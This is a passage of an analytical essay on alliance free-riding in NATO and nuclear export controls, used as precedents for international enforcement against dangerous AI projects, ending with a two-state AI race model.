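In 1982 Murdoch and Sandler estimated what determined the defence spending of 12 allies, including how each ally responded to the others' budgets. They used generalised least squares, a kind of regression that allows for national budgets that fluctuate by different amounts or move together. They reported that the results fitted the joint-product model well.

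Their 1984 paper dealt with the doctrine itself. According to Harrison's summary, the allies without nuclear weapons tended to spend more when the nuclear powers did, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would normally predict that they spend less. The budgets of the countries other than the United States also became more complementary after 1974, seven years after NATO adopted flexible response. Harrison links the later date to an announcement by the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, in 1974, and armies do take years to re-equip. But having two possible dates makes it easier to find a match with the theory, and 1974 was also the year after an oil shock that strained all the allies' budgets at once.

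A simpler test repeats Olson and Zeckhauser's comparison of allies' size and defence effort for other years. Sandler and Murdoch reviewed the earlier studies, all of which found that richer allies spent a significantly larger share of national income on defence from 1950 to 1966. After 1966, the rank correlation was significant only in 1973, during the Vietnam War. Sandler and Murdoch's own calculations for 1988 to 1999 showed no significant correlation in any year. The correlation fell from 0.31 in 1988 to 0.05 in 1996 and was 0.12 in 1999. The results changed little when they allowed for income per head and the length of exposed borders, or when they counted peacekeeping and foreign aid as part of the burden.

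Bruce Russett, who did one of the earlier studies, found that the correlation between a country's size and its defence burden had begun to fall markedly in 1961, well before the doctrine changed, which weakens the timing's apparent support for the joint-product model. With fifteen countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant in the usual two-sided test, so the test would often miss a moderate tendency for large allies to pay more. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, cite a regression by Oneal and Diehl covering 1950 to 1986, in which the effect of size on defence burden fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards but remained significant. The gap between large and small allies' burdens probably shrank a great deal in the late 1960s without disappearing.

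### Do burdens match benefits?

In their other test, Sandler and Murdoch used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each ally's share of NATO's military spending with its estimated share of the benefits. They estimated the benefit share by averaging the ally's shares of NATO's total GDP, population and exposed borders, since these are what armies protect.

The test subtracts each ally's benefit share from its spending share and ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their sign. It then adds up the ranks of the allies that overpay and, separately, the ranks of those that underpay. The smaller sum is the test statistic. Fifteen ranks add up to 120, so the statistic can be at most 60, and 25 or less would show a significant mismatch at the 5% level.

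From 1990 to 1998, the statistic was between 33 and 41. In 1999, after the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined, it was 45, against a critical value of 40. Sandler and Murdoch therefore could not reject the hypothesis that burdens and benefits had the same distribution, and they took this as evidence that the two matched.

That conclusion is too strong. Failing to reject a hypothesis means only that the data do not clearly contradict it, and a test on just fifteen countries can easily miss a real mismatch. In 1990, the United States paid 60.7% of NATO's military spending and received 29.9% of the estimated benefits, while Canada paid 2.3% and received 25.8%, mostly because of its long coastline. The test ranks these differences by size, so America's excess of 31 percentage points counts as 15 and Canada's shortfall of 24 points counts as 14, and the two nearly cancel out. Only four allies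 paid a larger share of the spending than they received of the benefits that year: the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Sandler and Murdoch list these as NATO's four largest allies, so the pattern fits Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that large allies bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

The test also measures whether overpayment and underpayment balance, not whether they are small. Suppose four allies each receive 25% of the benefits and pay 45%, 44%, 6% and 5% of the costs. The first two pay almost double their share and the other two pay less than a quarter of theirs, but the differences balance exactly, so the statistic takes its highest possible value, as it would if the payments were nearly fair.

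Earlier researchers had applied the same test and found a mismatch for 1960 and 1985, but none for 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 or 1990. The 1965 result fits the theory poorly, because NATO was still relying on massive nuclear retaliation and free-riding should have been at its worst.

Sandler and Murdoch attribute the exception in 1985 to Ronald Reagan's military build-up. In their view, it put so much money into strategic weapons and other armaments that defence became more of a public good and the other allies took advantage. According to Harrison, the United States' share of NATO's costs rose from 55.1% in 1980 to 72.0% in 1985, while its share of the benefits rose only from 31.1% to 34.1%.

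But the joint-product model also allows nearly the opposite explanation. If Washington was buying power for its own purposes around the world, its private benefit had grown while the other allies' had not. As the earlier example of two allies showed, that also makes the burden more lopsided. The test can't distinguish a rise in the public benefit from a rise in one member's private benefit.

Sandler and Murdoch also used 1998 data to see what enlarging NATO might do, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of GDP.

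| Membership | Countries counted | Correlation of size and burden | Test statistic | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO in 1999, without Iceland | 18 | 0.10 | 53 | 40 |
| Adding Slovenia and Slovakia | 20 | 0.14 | 61 | 52 |
| Adding Romania as well | 21 | 0.16 | 65 | 59 |
| Adding the three Baltic states as well | 24 | 0.37 | 78 | 81 |
| Adding five neutral countries as well | 29 | 0.30 | 103 | 127 |

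In the last two rows, the statistic is below the critical value, so burdens and benefits no longer match even by this lenient standard. Sandler and Murdoch concluded that expanding much beyond Romania would make NATO less efficient. They thought the Baltic states were unlikely to join, partly because Russia objected, but all three joined in 2004.

### Growth instead of budgets

Plümper and Neumayer reject comparisons of budget levels altogether. The United States had troops in 150 countries, while Denmark had no strategic interests beyond the North Atlantic and north-western Europe. The United States would have spent a larger share of its income than Denmark even if NATO had never existed, so a correlation between countries' size and their spending can't show that Denmark was free-riding. In joint-product terms, some of the American spending that Olson and Zeckhauser took for generosity to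 allies may have produced private benefits for the United States.

They instead studied how fast budgets grew. For 12 allies from 1956 to 1988, they estimated how much each ally's military spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending outpaced American spending. They controlled for economic growth and involvement in wars, among other things. They call an ally a free-rider if its two responses add up to less than 1. The next table gives their estimates and the sums calculated from them.

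| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
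| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| United Kingdom | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Every ally except Portugal falls short, although West Germany passes in one check, which excludes the Vietnam War years. An ally's GDP was barely correlated with its degree of free-riding (0.10). But excluding Portugal, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea free-rode much less (a correlation of −0.72).

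Much of the apparent disagreement with Sandler and his colleagues, who found little free-riding in much of the same period, comes from different definitions of free-riding. For Olson and Zeckhauser, a free-rider cuts its budget when an ally spends more. An ally that completely ignored the others' budgets would not meet that definition, but it would score 0 on Plümper and Neumayer's scale and count as a free-rider. Italy, which barely responded to either superpower's spending, comes close to this case. The Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey were free-riders by both definitions, because their spending tended to grow more slowly when American spending grew faster. In the joint-product model, most private benefits only shrink the cut that an ally makes, so sums well below 1 are roughly what one would expect.

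The finding about location supports the model, because a country next to the Warsaw Pact had the most to gain from troops on its own frontier, and those troops are a mostly private benefit. Plümper and Neumayer don't draw this conclusion. They doubt that the type of weapon matters much, since a superpower that can protect itself better may also be more willing to defend its allies. They think how closely allies' interests align matters more.

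They acknowledge that an ally can pass their test despite having contributed little all along, if it starts with a tiny army and increases its budget as fast as everyone else. Britain and France may also have scored poorly partly because their empires were ending, since countries with shrinking interests overseas have less reason to keep up with a superpower.

### The return of free-riding

In 2000 Sandler and Murdoch predicted that free-riding in NATO would get worse. The alliance was taking on peacekeeping and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which benefit countries whether or not they contribute, and only the largest allies were investing heavily in transport to distant wars.

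Later studies found much of what earlier researchers had predicted. Sandler and Shimizu found that allies' burdens and benefits stopped matching after 2002, and that 2010 was the first year since 1999 with evidence that rich allies were bearing a disproportionate share of the burden relative to poor ones. *NATO at 70* (Kim and Sandler, 2020) found clear evidence of this imbalance for 2011 to 2017. The next table lists in order the results of Sandler and the researchers he builds on.

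| Period | Did richer allies spend a significantly larger share of income? | Did burdens and benefits match? |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–66 | Yes | Not in 1960, but no mismatch found in 1965 |
| 1967–80 | Only in 1973 | No mismatch found |
| 1981–89 | No, though the correlation rose in the early 1980s | Not in 1985 |
| 1990–98 | No | No mismatch found |
| 1999–2009 | Almost never | Not after 2002 |
| 2010–17 | Yes | Not in 2010 |

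The pattern is suggestive, but nobody has measured the excludable share of defence's benefits. Researchers judge from doctrines, weapons and threats whether defence has become more public, and the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. For example, Kim and Sandler list Russian nationalism among the developments that made NATO's spending more public. One could as easily have predicted the reverse, because a threat to an ally's own territory is the classic reason for it to want its own troops.

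Breaking budgets down by type avoids some of this difficulty. In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) studied spending from 1991 to 2022 and found the most free-riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. We would expect this order if private benefits reduce free-riding, because spending on personnel provides jobs and flood relief at home, while an ally's bombers can often substitute for a country's own.

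Low spending can have causes other than free-riding. *Free riding network effects and burden sharing in defense cooperation networks* finds that countries with many bilateral defence agreements spend less, and attributes this more to efficiency than to free-riding, because cooperation lets them produce security more cheaply. But a test that measures only immediate responses may understate free-riding. *Free Riding Reconsidered* accounts for how one year's budget affects the next, and finds that free-riding has a larger effect in the long run than in the short run. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* reports little consensus on whether alliances affect military spending overall.

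Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may eventually provide a better test. Lanoszka notes in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that most European members spent less than 2% of GDP on defence in 2014, while the United States spent about 4%. European budgets have risen sharply since the invasion. The rise alone is weak evidence either way, because a greater threat makes both deterrence and an ally's own border troops more valuable. The differences between countries are more informative. Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia, have become some of NATO's heaviest spenders relative to income, although Sandler and Murdoch had expected Baltic membership to make burden-sharing worse. This fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding that location mattered more than size.

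### Spending for oneself and protecting others

Overall, the evidence supports the modest claim that states spend more on defence when they get something from it that their allies can't provide. But these tests only cover who pays or how one ally's budget responds to another's, so they don't measure whether NATO as a whole bought enough defence or how much of an ally's spending protected anyone else.

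This gap matters because some of the best contributors in the data were spending on things of little use to the alliance. Portugal, the only ally to pass Plümper and Neumayer's test, spent much of the period fighting colonial wars in Africa. (They put more weight on its dictatorship, and believe they have controlled for the wars. In its democratic years Portugal also counts as a free-rider, but the wars and the dictatorship ended at nearly the same time.)

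Between 1990 and 1998, Greece's share of NATO's military spending rose from 0.77% to 1.29%, and Turkey's from 1.05% to 1.84%. Sandler and Murdoch observe that these build-ups helped shift NATO's burden towards its smaller members. But Greece and Turkey were partly arming against each other, which gave an ally such as Norway no extra protection, even though it made the burden look more fairly shared in the statistics.

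Figures on AI enforcement could be misleading in a similar way. A government that restricts sales of harmless AI products to a rival would appear to be enforcing more without making anyone safer. Evidence that private gains increase enforcement would therefore not be enough to justify those gains. We would also need to know how much of the additional enforcement fell on dangerous projects.

### How far the comparison reaches

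The NATO evidence applies to AI only by inference, and the biggest difference between the cases weakens that inference considerably. Nearly every NATO ally had a private reason to maintain an army, whether a border, a coast or a restless province. Few states have an AI project near the frontier, so few would extend their own lead if a rival's project stopped. The United States and China would gain most, and each is the other's most likely target. The AI case therefore looks more like the second explanation of 1985, in which one member spends heavily for its own reasons and the burden becomes more lopsided, than like NATO after 1967, when private benefits were widely spread.

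NATO's members also had a common enemy, which Harrison describes as exceptional. In the two blocs that faced each other before 1914, most great powers treated their formal allies as rivals, and the evidence of free-riding is limited to France and Russia. In five of seven alliances before 1945, the smaller and poorer partners tended to carry the heavier burden, because their allies' forces could not easily reach the territory that needed defending. These cases support the idea that private benefits keep small states paying. They also show that states can spend heavily alongside allies they distrust. The relationship between the United States and China is closer to that situation than to NATO.

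Plümper and Neumayer's strongest result is that countries close to the danger did more. Distance wouldn't matter in this way if an AI escaped human control and threatened everyone, because no country would be far enough away to feel safe or close enough to feel specially responsible. It could matter if the danger were domination by a rival. Japan and Taiwan have more to fear from Chinese military AI than Portugal does, so they might contribute more to stopping it.

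Another account of NATO's burdens may carry over better. Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, argue that the United States paid most because it usually initiated joint action, not because it was large. In their model, one state proposes an action that is worth doing only if a second state contributes. The second state offers as little as it can without driving the initiator to look for another partner. In the earlier game, a job that cost 14 was worth 10 to each of two states. If looking for another partner isn't worthwhile, the ally offers just 4. The initiator covers the remaining 10 and gains nothing, while the ally gains 6.

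Fang and Ramsay expect allies to contribute less when the world is tightly divided into two blocs than when the division is looser, because a tight division leaves the initiator few other partners. When many countries are unaligned, allies do not offer enough to stop the initiator from looking elsewhere, which is their explanation for the fall in contributions after the Cold War. Washington has few alternative partners for AI enforcement, so by this reasoning the Netherlands, as the home of ASML, could have held out for almost all of the joint gain. That it gave up sales to China anyway suggests that American pressure mattered more than the model allows. Still, in the model, an initiator can use its private gain to make up for what a reluctant partner refuses to contribute.

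NATO's effort to curb the spread of nuclear weapons is the part of its work that most resembles stopping a dangerous AI project. Sandler and Murdoch class its benefits as purely public, but they were thinking of what the allies gained as possible victims. Several allies also sold nuclear technology, and a supplier can have commercial reasons to care who else gets to sell it.

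## Nuclear export controls: safety motives and suppliers' advantage

Critics of self-interested enforcement expect a visible private gain to drive away the states whose cooperation an enforcer needs. The long history of nuclear technology provides evidence on this. The states that did most to keep others from getting the bomb had bombs themselves, and several also sold reactors and fuel. Other governments saw what these states gained and complained about it from the start.

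Most of the disputes concern two processes, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, a little for reactor fuel and a lot for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used fuel. A state that can enrich or reprocess is much closer to a weapon than one that has only a reactor.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should run the dangerous parts of the world's nuclear industry. In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) describes the committee's report and the plan that followed as a grand disarmament scheme. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He had added penalties for violations,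 which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls.

Each side proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. If the arrangement then broke down, the United States would still be armed and would know where the Soviet plants were. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with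 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

American motives were mixed. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm, a position consistent with both fear of attack and a wish to keep the monopoly. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, while the commission was meeting. In August it passed a law restricting nuclear cooperation even with Britain and Canada, its wartime partners. Eliza Gheorghe writes in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that leaders in Washington thought the United States should be the only country with nuclear weapons.

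The Soviet objection was reasonable but may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. Gheorghe attributes the plan's failure mainly to the intense rivalry between the two powers, which would have made any joint scheme difficult. Restraint had failed completely by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the American advantage was one cause among several.

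### Selling reactors to keep control of them

Secrecy did not work for long. By the early 1950s, Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors and, according to Gheorghe, were largely willing to sell them. President Eisenhower responded in December 1953 with Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear help to countries that promised not to build a bomb. The Soviet Union soon started a similar programme. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarises research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller on this shift from secrecy to sharing. The two rivals then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections and accounting rules, known as safeguards, are meant to reveal whether a country is diverting material to weapons.

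In joint-product terms, the activity was now selling nuclear technology. Sales produced a private benefit, market share, and a public one, the seller's control over how the buyer used the technology. American officials wanted a large part of India's nuclear business for both reasons. They and Soviet officials each feared that the other side would be too lax.

Gheorghe found that India got better technology, cheaper finance and looser conditions by playing its suppliers off against one another, and that it refused international safeguards on the plants it imported. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the Americans were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the many benefits Moscow could provide. Canada supplied a reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and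 an American company helped to design India's reprocessing plant. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974.

As joint-product theory predicts, the suppliers did more of what brought them a private gain, which in this case was selling. A private gain supports restraint only if the provider earns it by withholding something or making others withhold it.

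### West Germany's deal with Brazil

The Indian test persuaded Washington that civilian nuclear exports could be used to make bombs. A year later, on 27 June 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants for about 12 billion marks. *Roots of animosity* (Hilfrich 2014) describes the deal as West Germany's largest export deal up to then and the first to give a developing country everything needed to make and reprocess nuclear fuel. Brazil had a military government and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

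When the Americans objected, the Germans suspected a commercial motive. Peter Hermes, the West German negotiator, argued that American companies might take the deal if West Germany delayed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt granted that President Carter had idealistic motives, but told the Italian prime minister that large parts of American industry, politics and the unions were thinking about competition.

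Brazilians were even more suspicious. In mid-1975, the American ambassador reported in *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* that Brazilians usually dismissed talk of proliferation as a cover for commercial and political aims. The local press portrayed the United States as a disappointed suitor trying to keep Brazil from a new admirer. The ambassador thought Brazilian and German sources had encouraged this view, but he also found it among Brazilians of every political opinion.

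Their suspicion had some basis. According to Sarkar (2019), *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, the French share of nuclear plants sold to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% to 18% between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, and the German share rose from 7.5% to 20%. The United States was losing customers to its allies while asking them to sell less. In July 1974 it had also stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for other countries, which made it look like an unreliable supplier.

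Brazil first approached Westinghouse, an American company, and turned to the Germans only after Washington refused to let Westinghouse export the sensitive technology. This is the best evidence against a purely commercial motive, because a government that mainly wanted the contract could have had it. Similar evidence is missing for AI, where Washington has restricted Chinese companies much more than its own.

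But once a government has restricted its own companies, it has a commercial reason to want foreign competitors restricted too. An earlier committee of nuclear exporters had openly aimed to stop any seller from gaining an advantage through weaker rules. So the campaign against the German deal could have been partly commercial even if the ban on Westinghouse came from a sincere concern for safety.

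Confidential American papers show both motives. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* reported to President Ford in early 1976 that officials had spent almost two years looking for a new nuclear agreement with Brazil that would address their worries about proliferation and keep the Brazilian market open for American reactors and fuel. The attached study mentioned the charge that American concern "masked commercial pique".

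American officials cared about influence as well as sales. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a July 1974 policy paper that gives the danger of nuclear war as the basis of American policy. The paper adds that the spread of nuclear technology would make other countries feel more independent and so reduce American influence. Keeping that influence was a positional gain from restraint, and a bigger one than a reactor contract. The Brazilians who complained that Washington wanted to keep them dependent were closer to the truth than the Germans who worried about Westinghouse.

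Carter pressed harder than Ford had. At talks in February 1977, American officials asked for a halt to exports of reprocessing technology, and the Germans replied that this would discriminate against poor countries. Warren Christopher, of the State Department, said the United States would accept such discrimination if it prevented a nuclear catastrophe. The German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, called the American approach "technological colonialism". The Germans also had commercial interests at stake, and Schmidt had shown the American secretary of state figures on the jobs at risk in the German nuclear industry. Hilfrich also found that some officials in the German foreign ministry opposed the deal for the same reasons as the Americans.

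The deal survived in a reduced form. According to the Wilson Center, American pressure under Ford had already removed centrifuges, the more efficient enrichment machines, from the package and added an IAEA safeguards agreement. The ambassador in Brazil gave a different reason for the missing centrifuges: West Germany had developed them with Britain and the Netherlands and was not free to sell them. West Germany kept its contract but agreed to make no more like it. By 2001 Brazil had finished only one of the eight planned reactors. Meanwhile its navy had secretly developed its own centrifuges, which export controls could not have withheld. Brazil renounced nuclear explosives in 1990 and joined the treaty in 1998.

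### The suppliers' club in London

US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger faced a free-rider problem. In August 1974 he told his staff that no new nuclear power would threaten the United States before it threatened fifty other countries. He did not want America to charge around the world "like Don Quixote" when others had more at stake, though he expected it would end up leading anyway. He responded by bringing the main nuclear suppliers together. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union first met in London in April 1975, and the group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

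France was the hardest to persuade, and the Germans and Japanese were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats feared looking like members of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

His advisers also thought that France had something to gain, since new nuclear powers would erode its status and the enrichment plants it had invested in would lose business if every customer built its own. They were using these private gains to recruit France. In London, unlike in the earlier example of two allies, most members had some benefit of their own to protect, and a common rule reduced each seller's fear of losing orders to a less scrupulous competitor.

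The group finished its guidelines that November. Members would demand safeguards on a list of exports and show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection, including those they had built themselves. France refused, and Kissinger would not risk losing France over it.

The suppliers' cooperation soon affected South Korea, which had been trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, partly to have the option of building a bomb. Gheorghe describes how American officials persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, while Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington also threatened to stop funding the reactors that American companies had already sold to South Korea. The Americans had won that business from Britain a few years earlier with low-interest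 government credit and political pressure. Their commercial success gave them a way to enforce their demands, since South Korea depended on them. South Korea started to back down in January 1976 and gave up its attempt by 1981.

Countries outside the club resented it. Iran, Brazil and Yugoslavia were among those that called it a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. An American memorandum of March 1977, Nonproarchive's *Carter. NLC-7-32-1-1-7* (1977), considers whether to admit Brazil and lists several objections, including that countries close to having a bomb would form a new pressure group and weaken the rules. The resentment may have made the Soviet Union more timid about enforcement. According to a German account in the University of Maryland's digital archive, diplomats in Bonn thought Moscow was keeping quiet about the Brazilian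 deal because it did not want poor countries to see it as America's partner in "atomic" imperialism.

In 1978 the group had the IAEA publish its guidelines, partly to answer the charge that it was a secret cartel. It then stopped meeting for over a decade because its members disagreed, chiefly about inspecting all of a buyer's plants. Outside complaints seem to have played little part. Meetings resumed after the Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how far Iraq had got with foreign help.

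Gheorghe credits the group with much of the slowdown in the spread of nuclear weapons. By her count, seven countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely, and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea joined the nuclear powers and South Africa left them. She argues that a supplier cartel can form when rivalry between great powers is mild or when there is only one great power, and that buyers then can't play suppliers off against each other.

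The timing fits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The group held no meetings for most of the period from 1975 to 1990, although its guidelines stayed in force and the United States kept pressing members to go beyond them. Demand for reactors also collapsed in those years, partly because of cost and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The South Korean case is more persuasive than the totals because one can trace the pressure from the suppliers to the buyer. But Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviews South Korea, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan and considers optimism about American persuasion misplaced. Sarkar concludes that the United States partly succeeded, and did better with France, to which it had something to offer, than with West Germany.

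### The treaty as bargain and as collusion

The suppliers' rules supplemented the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was signed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

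The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the five nuclear powers a legal exception for their own weapons and brought customers to sellers of nuclear technology. West Germany signed mainly because the treaty protected its right to use and export civilian technology. Critics usually complain that the treaty makes a temporary advantage permanent. India had already objected to the IAEA's safeguards as a way for the haves to keep the have-nots down. Even Hermes, representing a treaty member, told the Soviet ambassador that poor countries could not understand why nuclear powers restricted them while neglecting their own promise to disarm.

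Brazil's refusal to sign shows how a visible advantage can harm cooperation, and how hard that harm is to measure. In 1967 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission toured South America. Unredacted's *Nuclear Intelligence via Three Martinis* (2017) retells an American report that hard-liners in Brazil's government saw his visit as an attempt to win Brazil's signature with "goodies" and an implied threat. Refusing became a matter of national pride. But the refusal also helped the foreign minister at home and kept open the option of a nuclear explosive, so Brazil might have refused a fairer treaty too.

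In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) treat the nonproliferation treaty as both a bargain and a cartel. They argue that the superpowers had learned from early proliferation how much a nuclear-armed ally could disrupt an alliance, so they colluded to coerce states that held out. Coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers could sustain it only because most states complied willingly under the bargain.

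An example with invented numbers shows why each half of the arrangement needs the other. Suppose 100 states could build a bomb, coercing one of them costs 1, and each superpower would pay up to 15 to ensure that none of them builds one.

| States that must be coerced | Cost if one superpower acts alone | Cost to each if they share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | Either would act alone, but would rather the other did |
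| 20 | 20 | 10 | They act only together |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | They do not act |

Most states will comply willingly only if they expect someone to stop their neighbours. If they begin to doubt this, the number of holdouts rises from 20 to 50, coercion becomes too great a burden, and their doubts prove correct. Sharing that burden is only part of the reason for the superpowers to collude. According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, Coe and Vaynman think each superpower also wanted to avoid being exploited by the other, which could have happened if one restrained its allies while the other armed its own.

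Coe and Vaynman support their account with records of the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement reduced proliferation substantially, although earlier studies had found otherwise. In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that they neglect the wider Cold War. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement mainly because the Soviet Union had achieved nuclear parity and both superpowers wanted to settle the position of West Germany.

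On either account, the enforcers' self-interest did not prevent cooperation. The historian Francis Gavin, quoted in the forum, doubts that the United States was trying to provide a public good, and says any such goods may have been "welcome by-products" of its strategy. Nearly every state has nevertheless joined the treaty. The nuclear order is unequal, but a country without a bomb usually prefers that its neighbours have none either, and it could not have arranged that alone. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. American promises to defend allies also help explain this.

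### Where AI differs

The London suppliers' group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked between rivals because both superpowers already had the bomb. Stopping South Korea or Romania from getting it put neither superpower at a disadvantage to the other. With AI, the United States and China would mainly be restraining each other, so the Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. Amodei's proposal to slow down while tightening controls on China has the same weakness as that plan's order of steps, because the leader would keep its advantage while the rival accepted limits.

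AI is also worth far more commercially than nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), which proposes sharing some AI technology in return for restraint, points out that almost building a nuclear weapon has little value. A country that stops halfway therefore loses very little. AI research earns money at every step, in medicine or in software, so a country that stops gives up income immediately and for as long as it holds back. The enforcer also gains more. West Germany's biggest nuclear export deal was worth 12 billion marks over many years, whereas China spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on imported semiconductors. A reactor contract was enough to make allies doubt American motives, so a lead in AI will make a rival doubt them too.

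The nuclear bargain also depended on a rough division between civilian and military technology. Suppliers could sell a country reactors for electricity but refuse it the enrichment and reprocessing plants that would bring it close to a bomb. India showed that the division was imperfect, but it still gave suppliers something useful to offer. AI has no equally clear division. A model that finds software flaws can help repair a network or attack it, and chips such as the H20 have both harmless and dangerous uses. An enforcer that withholds the dangerous technology will therefore also withhold much of the useful technology, and will have less to offer in exchange for restraint.

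AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. India benefited from playing several nuclear suppliers against one another, but a Chinese chip factory that needs the most advanced lithography machines can buy them only from ASML. This advantage applies less to chips, and not at all to finished models that anyone can copy once their developer has released them for download.

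## Whether the enforcer's lead lowers or raises the danger

American pressure kept South Korea from getting a nuclear bomb without making American bombs more dangerous. AI enforcement may be different, because a state that halts a rival's project will usually continue its own. The private gain that motivates the enforcement is a better position for the state's own project, which could also escape control.

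Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *The Free World Must Prevail*, thinks the lead makes the remaining project safer. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. Amodei's plan to slow down by no more than the American lead relies on the same idea. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would want to use its lead for safety. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", and in their view it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

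### A race between two states

Much of the formal work on this question builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, several teams race to build a transformative AI. A team that skimps on safety is more likely to win, which gives the others a reason to skimp too. How much they skimp depends partly on their "enmity", a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

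Roussel and colleagues adapted this model to two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. They also allowed a disaster to be much worse than losing. Four quantities determine what happens:

- the capability gap, $\Delta$, which is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, $W$, from 0 to 1;
- the cost of losing control, $C$, where 1 means that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good;
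- technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, which is high when nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence.

In this model, if a state races and wins, both states face a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win, and in that case there is no risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

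When both states do the same thing, the front-runner wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}} .$$

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B = 0.15/\sigma$. Comparing the expected results of racing and pausing gives a threshold for each state. The front-runner pauses even against a racing laggard if

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1,$$

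and the laggard joins a pausing front-runner if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\,(1-e^{-B})\,P - 1 .$$

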